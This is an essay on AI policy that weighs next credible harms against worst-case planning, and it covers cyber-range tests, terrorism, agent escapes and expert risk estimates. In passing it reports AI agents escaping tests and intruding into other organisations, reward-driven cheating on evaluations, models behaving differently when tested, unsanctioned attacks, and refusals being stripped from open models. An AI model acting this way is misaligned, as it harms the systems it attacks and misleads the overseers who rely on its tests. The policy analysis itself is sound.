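# AI policy for the next concrete harms or for the worst case

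## Short-term and long-term AI risks: the terms and the dispute

AI policy is the set of laws, regulations and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Policymakers have to decide which harms to target. A legislature can target the harms it can see coming, such as fraud with cloned voices, a chatbot that manipulates a child, or software that helps an amateur break into a hospital's computers. It can also target the worst outcomes its members can imagine, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that permanently escapes human control, and judge every rule by how it changes the odds of those outcomes.

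Lawmakers sometimes address both immediate harms and the worst case. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) described US state legislatures working in the same season on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe. But legislative time and political goodwill are limited, and these bills need different justifications. Unlike a bill about chatbots and children, a bill about catastrophe requires either a view on whether AI could end civilisation or a good reason for acting without one.

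A *next credible harm* is a harm that is not yet common but has a known pathway, a demonstrated capability and someone or something likely to cause it soon. *Worst-case planning* means choosing policy by its effect on the most severe outcome that the planner thinks possible, even when its probability is low or unknown.

### The technical vocabulary

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on a pair of numbers. Training compute has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

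A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, where "general-purpose" means that the same model can write code, translate a contract and explain a blood test. A model at the frontier this year will soon be ordinary. Legislators need a fixed test, so the US state laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

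An *evaluation* tests a model's abilities or how it tends to behave. The evaluations that matter most for catastrophic risk test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network unaided or guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. According to the United States Studies Centre, California's law requires companies to publish how they have tested for such capabilities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and adjust their behaviour accordingly, so passing an evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

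An *incident report* is an account that a company, or sometimes a member of the public, sends to an authority after something has gone wrong or may have gone wrong. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Both companies and the public can submit them, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

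The last term, *open-weight model*, refers to a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access through a website can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people can deploy advanced open-weight models anywhere, including in countries with no frontier developers of their own. IISD, reporting on the same international review, notes that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and to trace. A legislature that waits for harm before acting will have fewer tools left if the model is open-weight.

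### Four meanings in one pair of words

People who argue about which AI harms deserve attention usually sort them into "near-term" and "long-term". The labels sound like a matter of dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions that researchers had given and found four separate things in them:

- capability: whether the harm comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems;
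- timing: whether the effects on society are immediate or far off (their own word for this is "impacts");
- certainty: whether the harm is well understood or speculative;
- severity: whether to consider harms of every size or to put the very large ones first (they write "extremity").

Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by timing, as the ones society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. An injustice that today's software causes but nobody notices for thirty years fits neither definition.

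Once the four are separated, it is easy to find harms that don't fit the usual labels. A harm can be soon but severe. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, gives the example of machine learning in critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill a great many people. A mediocre system in charge of a power grid could cause such an accident without superhuman intelligence. A harm can also be distant but mild. Suppose household robots are everywhere in twenty years and regularly scratch floors and break plates. This harm would come from far more advanced AI, but it would be too minor to justify founding a research institute.

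Present AI systems can also have effects far in the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether current algorithms might irreversibly entrench inequality, and whether applications that need large amounts of data are already changing people's expectations of privacy. They place most of their own research in this category and think the field has neglected it, partly because a split between short-term and long-term risks has no place for it.

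The four are not independent. Anyone who wants to work on the largest harms will probably have to accept more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between severity and certainty drives much of the dispute. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is about how certain the harm is and whether anyone can do useful work on it yet, not how bad it would be. There was a similar mismatch in 2016, when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed they were coming soon.

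Some of the disagreement would remain even if the terms were perfectly defined. A person who believes that society owes most to its worst-off members has reason to work on AI and social justice regardless of the forecasts. Someone else may give future people the same weight as people alive today. The dispute also depends heavily on a factual question, how fast AI is progressing, because fast progress brings the harms of advanced systems sooner.

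That last link has shifted since 2020, when a harm from much more advanced AI was almost by definition a distant one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped testing environments and hacked other organisations. An AI system escaping its test had been a standard "long-term" worry, but it happened within six years and fell short of catastrophe.

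### The quarrel of 2023

Two short, civil papers for a small readership described the two camps well before the public heard of them. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed ways to reconcile them. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the field had split into two seemingly separate communities, one focused on privacy and algorithmic bias and the other on broadly superhuman AI, and that it was a mistake to see their subjects as disconnected.

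On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that people found the most severe ones hard to raise, but few replies to the statement discussed the preamble at length.

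*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change already had a claim to be global priorities. It added that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they did not think so, it was unclear why the risk was urgent. This reply objects to a claim about severity on grounds of timing, and it overlooks that urgency depends on how long the protection takes to build as well as on when the harm is due. For example, a flood wall that takes ten years to build is urgent even if the flood is nine years away.

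At the end of June, the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It described talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) as fearmongering and asked for discussion of "actual risks". Within weeks, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, both with ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to suppose people cannot worry about two things at once, particularly when the two are connected. If algorithms that hook people on their phones feed a mental health crisis, they argued, that crisis will weaken society's response to every other threat.

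Their weightier complaint was that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms run tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain for the same reason, since sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse than wasting a blood test. Price and Connelly took no side on whether AI threatens human survival. They said only that *Nature* could not possibly have the expertise to rule it out. This is a strong argument against dismissing the risk, but it is less useful to a legislature, because a danger can deserve attention long before anybody knows which rule would reduce it.

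The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued forcefully for the opposite view in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, printed in Scientific American in February 2024. The concrete harms they listed were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and traumatic piecework for the people who label training data. They accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and they urged policymakers to rely on research into the harms of AI and of handing authority to automated systems.

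The essay makes two further claims, which have fared differently from its list of harms. The first is that language models are in effect "enormous Magic 8 Balls", with no understanding and no ability to reason. That description is very hard to reconcile with agents that can get out of a test and into another company's computers. The second is that concern about extinction draws attention away from people who are suffering now. This is an empirical claim, and Hanna and Bender offered little evidence for it beyond the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in the summer of 2023, which they thought toothless. The harms on the list do not depend on either claim, since a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful if the software behind it can reason.

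Some writers declined to pick a side. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) wanted the doomsday risks taken seriously and the present harms discussed as well. But most of the public argument in 2023 was about harms already in the news and human extinction. The harms in between got much less attention, although they include the next credible ones. An essay from the Trust & Technology Initiative had already argued for studying them. Work on present harms tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias, for example, became a recognised problem after journalists exposed a parole-scoring tool that courts were already using. Work on human-level AI is so abstract that it gives little guidance on what to do this year. The essay relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new and often cannot change them once it is mature.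 As a way out, it suggests studying the effects that current research trends could have in five to fifteen years. At the pace of the past few years, even five years may be too long a horizon.

### Where the law stood in late 2026

State legislatures acted while the camps still disagreed. California's governor signed the first US state law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York's legislature passed one the same year. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its requirement for a yearly independent audit as the main step beyond the other two laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the features all three share. The three laws mainly address catastrophic risks, and the states have dealt with chatbots,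 hiring and bias in separate bills.

The European Union's AI Act addresses both kinds of concern. Its obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). New transparency rules, meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with a machine, also took effect on 2 August. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

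The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override the states over the following year were all executive or agency actions. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill's Democratic sponsor might proceed without her Republican co-author, and that the new draft would leave stricter state laws in force.

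Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, has proposed dividing AI regulation between the states and the federal government by type of risk. At a Washington panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said that states should keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months.

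## What makes a harm credible enough to plan for

Fiefia's proposal sorts harms mainly by how bad they could get and how far they spread. A legislature also has to decide whether a harm is likely enough to deserve a law at all. For a next credible harm, that depends on four tests:

- pathway: someone can describe how the AI system would lead to the damage, step by step, without a gap in the middle;
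- capability: a real system has done the difficult part, at least under test;
- actor: somebody wants to cause the harm and could, or a system already in use is apt to cause it unintended;
- time: the harm could arrive within the few years that a law takes to pass and come into force.

The tests are matters of degree, and they leave out severity on purpose. A harm can pass all of them and be trivial.

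Harms that are already common are also credible enough to plan for, but a lawmaker can study them by counting victims. Deepfake fraud, for example, hurts people every day, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next credible harms have few or no victims so far, so the evidence has to come from tests, near misses and what attackers are known to want.

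A harm is merely conceivable when there is a story about it but no worked-out pathway to it. In a 2025 study, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tried to rule out ways that AI might cause human extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but it could not rule out an AI secretly making enormous quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both long-standing sceptics of technological doom, ask why an AI able to commandeer that much industry unnoticed couldn't simply build more warheads. The question is fair, and the difficulty of answering it suggests that no one has worked out much of the pathway.

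*Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. A harm can be near certain even if AI contributes almost nothing to it. If a library book explains a crime as well as a chatbot does, the crime is credible, but a rule about chatbots won't prevent much of it. So a planner needs the four tests to decide whether to worry about a harm, and an estimate of marginal risk to decide whether to address it through AI policy.

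### Cyberattack

AI cyberattack is the best-measured case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them without human help. In its earlier ranges, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next-best model, according to the AISI figures in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

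That was weak evidence about how a well-run company would fare, because the networks were small and undefended, as AISI pointed out in May, and the attack began after somebody had got in. So AISI spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route in. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker started without a login and had to take administrative control of the fictional company's research computers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

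Two OpenAI models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation by 1 December. Mathur gives the December counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
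| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services might fail, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

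The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections. Automated defences were running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though AISI had meant them to work for that access. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. An earlier outside test also found limits. In September the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm's report, says the model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none in the top tier.

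Still, the older model failed Zero Energy every time, so the easy conditions can't fully explain the result. AISI also thinks its test probably understates what the two newer models can do. This is enough to treat the capability criterion as met for planning purposes.

The actor test is easier because people already attack banks for money, and some now use AI to do it. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a 26-year-old accused of hacking several South Korean banks with AI tools, and a group that used three companies' models against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. None of these attacks brought down a major institution.

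Marginal risk is less certain, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The price suggests they could help a great deal, since breaking into a hardened network normally takes scarce specialists and almost anyone can afford $168. But the attacker would need a model without working safeguards, which in practice probably means an open-weight one. In mid-2026 AISI found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before everyone else has the same abilities. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could match the December results in 2027.

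Forecasts of this kind have a poor record because they have underestimated the speed of progress. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the new models released that spring exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Counting Zero Energy, AISI's forecasts had been too slow three times in about a year, and few organisations are better placed to judge. When experts say that a cyber capability is a few years off, planners should probably assume it will arrive sooner.

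### Mass-casualty terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out how it came about. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a "credible concern". It defines "major" as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold taken from frontier AI laws. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

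Official concern isn't one of the four tests, though, and the case looks different depending on the weapon.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the pre-mortem, expects each of these harms to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he says that retraining an open model to stop refusing harmful requests costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that anyone can already download some 15,000 models with the refusals removed.

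For biological and chemical weapons, the rest of the pathway is much harder to judge. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and some skill. Casper concedes that these risks are more uncertain, partly because little research is public and partly because no major incident has happened. People have consulted models about toxic compounds, which shows interest but doesn't establish how much the models could help them. Casper still expects credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". For a biological attack, that estimate is based on trends in capability, since there are no cases to extrapolate from.

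The evidence on conventional weapons is firmer. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They described using the big commercial chatbots since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." Juelich, who also worked on the pre-mortem, says none of this has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for such attacks from four leading chatbots.

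Terrorism specialists are often less alarmed by these threats. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' operations and describes many of the feared threats as hypothetical. It notes that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

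The point about cheap technology now supports the opposite conclusion, since a chatbot subscription is about as cheap and adaptable as technology gets. But the sceptics are right that nobody has measured the marginal risk. Boko Haram killed thousands of people before it had chatbots, and interviews with former members can't establish how many later deaths depended on them. A plan that investigators judge viable may also be no better than one a determined person could have assembled from other sources.

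An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to give conventional attacks about the same importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The four tests support that, because a conventional attack planned with a chatbot passes all of them, though there is some doubt about how much the chatbot contributed. A biological attack could be far worse, but it passes the actor test more clearly than the other three tests.

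### Agents that enter other people's systems

Some writers still think loss of control would take much more advanced AI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues for worrying about narrow systems, but it lists loss of control among the risks that depend on artificial general intelligence, a future system able to do almost everything humans can.

The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 were part of a wider pattern. Agents built by those two companies, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of systems that year, including those of businesses and public bodies in the United States and Australia, according to Harvard Gazette. In July, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had got into parts of its working infrastructure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that OpenAI connected the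 intrusion with its internal cyber tests, run with reduced safeguards. Agents also acted against real people and organisations outside a test run by AISI, a government tester, which was comparing two cyber ranges across seven models and 122 runs.

The Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence that any agent acted of its own volition. In its account of the Hugging Face case, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a virtually unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment. The article also says that every prominent incident involved models that were being tested, and it finds no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

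If the sceptical account is correct, the harm is more credible. A machine repeating what its training rewarded is a known pathway, unlike a machine developing a will of its own, and it will recur wherever the same conditions do. Those conditions are common. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The sceptical account matters more for the choice of remedy, since it points towards better containment and training.

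By late 2026, then, unintended intrusion was already a current harm. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the timing and certainty of the risk had changed, while its severity had stayed low. Anyone who had set it aside as a long-term risk, expecting it to arrive only with general intelligence, was wrong about the timing. The next credible harm of this kind is an intrusion that does serious damage, for instance by disabling a hospital's records.

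### Extinction through loss of control

Human extinction would take far more than these intrusions. An AI system would have to survive attempts to shut it down, gather resources, and then have both a reason and the means to kill everybody. The 2026 incidents demonstrate something like an early step. The later steps remain conjecture, and the greenhouse-gas scenario that survived RAND's scrutiny doesn't explain how they would happen.

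The capability test is hard to apply to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes loss of control a priority and calls for researchers to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for abilities that undermine control. Until they do, people will disagree about which test results count as a warning. No one can say when extinction through loss of control would happen, either. It therefore fails the tests as they stand, but that reflects the evidence available and doesn't mean the probability is zero.

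When planners lack direct evidence, they turn to expert opinion. The largest recent collection of it is a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which a panel answered the same questions over several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The study began in September 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, panellists who knew the subject divided 100% probability among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms.

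The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and organisations carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both fell to 12%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell from about 17% to 9%.

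These numbers are startling and easy to misuse. Saeri and colleagues describe them as averages of expert beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. Some panellists volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Some risks had as few as 34 raters. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. The team found its results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means 20% could be 2%. The format may also have raised the estimates, because people dividing 100 points among five boxes will often put a few in the last one. That might help explain why none of the 24 very different risks came out below 5%.

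The money threshold also needs care, because a very bad five years of AI-assisted fraud might count as a catastrophe without any single disaster. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after learning that some risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

The Delphi panel also did not estimate the chance of extinction. Earlier forecasting tournaments set a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the Delphi study, 800 million deaths rather than one million, but even that is far short of extinction. Their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

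The study can show that serious concern is common among people who work on AI risk, and roughly how they rank the dangers. This helps a planner with a limited budget. But it can't explain how a harm would happen or replace a demonstration that it can. The panel also disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

### Credible catastrophes

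A harm can now be both credible and catastrophic, at least by the standard of US state law. A cyberattack that costs $1 billion has a known pathway and willing attackers, and a model that can carry out much of the attack already exists. Anyone who wants policy to address the next credible harms has to plan for it. The Breakthrough Journal writers, though sceptics, reach much the same position. They want less attention to extinction and more to plausible catastrophes, with each pathway examined separately. The case for planning is weaker but not absurd at the Delphi study's higher bar of $100 billion or a million deaths. Extinction is still not credible enough to plan for by this test.

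The tests favour harms that involve an event and a culprit. TechTarget made a similar observation about governments, which act quickly on security threats, because they are easy to identify and attribute, and slowly on lost jobs or concentrated power. The Delphi panel put the centralisation of power among its five most severe risks, but this risk would do badly on the actor test because many companies and governments could bring it about together without any of them intending to.

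Judgments about which harms are credible also go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2026, a careful planner would have said, correctly, that no model had shown it could break into a hardened network unaided, but by December at least one had. A finding that a harm is not yet credible should carry a date, and someone should be responsible for rechecking it within months.

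## The argument for writing rules for the next harms

A harm can be credible without deserving the next law. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased software and rogue AI, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). No legislature can give all of these equal care. One school of thought would start with the next credible harms. Its supporters seldom set out the whole case in one place, and some of them disagree sharply with one another, but it comes down to five premises:

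1. A rule needs evidence about the harm if it is to be well aimed.
2. Close harms supply that evidence, and remote ones mostly don't.
3. People can agree to act on a close harm while disagreeing about extinction.
4. Legislators can later tighten the rules, and strengthen the regulators, that they create for close harms.
5. Broad precaution, meaning heavy restrictions on AI in general in case something terrible happens, is expensive.

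If all five premises are true, legislatures should act now and write rules proportionate to the next harms. The argument depends most on the premise about tightening rules later. If that premise is false, a legislature could fix several small problems and still be unprepared for a large one.

### Evidence and aim

Suppose a legislature wants to stop criminals from using AI to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. It could require AI models to refuse to write them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why that would fail. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a thief or a marketer, so the rule would block honest work and stop few thieves. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better. Legislators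 learn this by studying how real attacks unfold, which nobody can do for an attack that exists only in a scenario.

But good evidence takes time, and AI changes quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does nothing or does harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular solution. They note that the evidence is robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but that for the risks of future systems it comes mostly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This favours writing rules for near-term harms, but it also means that a legislature that follows the evidence will keep regulating whatever is easiest to study.

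### How much evidence is enough

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published an article calling for "evidence-based AI policy". They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies, which are hard to reverse.

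Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence delays action and that the available evidence is already skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can train a model to stop making hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain. There is also no record of a disaster before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

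Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof, and that five of the seventeen authors on the 2024 article had industry ties not disclosed there. This history is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't settle the argument, because both careful people and people with something to hide ask for more evidence.

The more useful part of their reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. A *substantive* rule limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. A *process* rule limits how they do it, as a labelling law does, and might require AI companies to test models and keep records. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

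Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. One of the less obvious measures would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers now warn companies against writing down dangers because a plaintiff might find the record. If every developer had to keep such documents, and a court could see whose were worst, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by writing nothing down.

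They too quickly treat the danger of some companies doing unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible. That is plausible for registration but less so for outside assessments. Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, points out that there aren't enough qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously. A process rule that requires more audits than they can do well may produce unreliable reports.

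Still, the two sides have moved closer. By mid-2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were recommending tests before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all of these as process measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) widened the definition of evidence to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms. Under that definition, a test in which a model breaks into a realistic network counts as evidence, even if no criminal has yet done the same. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk mainly through disclosure and reporting. The two sides still disagree about when the evidence justifies a ban or a condition on release.

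### Who holds the evidence

Near-term harms give regulators evidence only if someone reports them. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how easily an incident can go unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report. The regulator may have learned of both incidents from the news.

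Courts also obtain evidence, but only after someone has been harmed. In Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa complains that American law is "obsessed" with enforcement after the fact, when something horrible has happened and the parties litigate over who was responsible. Ajunwa wants regulatory systems in place before anyone needs them, which is an argument for planning around the next harm.

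Near misses are the most promising source, since they leave a record without the casualties. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential near-miss database, with shared categories for root causes, alongside mandatory testing and bodies that audit models and replicate companies' claims. The aviation model is in tension with the proposal to let courts compare safety documents. Aviation gets candid reports by keeping them confidential, whereas the courtroom proposal relies on companies' fear of exposure. A legislature could use both, but it would have to specify which documents a plaintiff may see.

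Close harms supply evidence only if the law requires people to report them, so the first rule for a close harm should usually be a reporting rule. Even a complete record might reveal little about a very different kind of danger. The record of nine successful shuttle flights, for example, was accurate but didn't show that a later flight would be safe.

### Acting without agreeing on extinction

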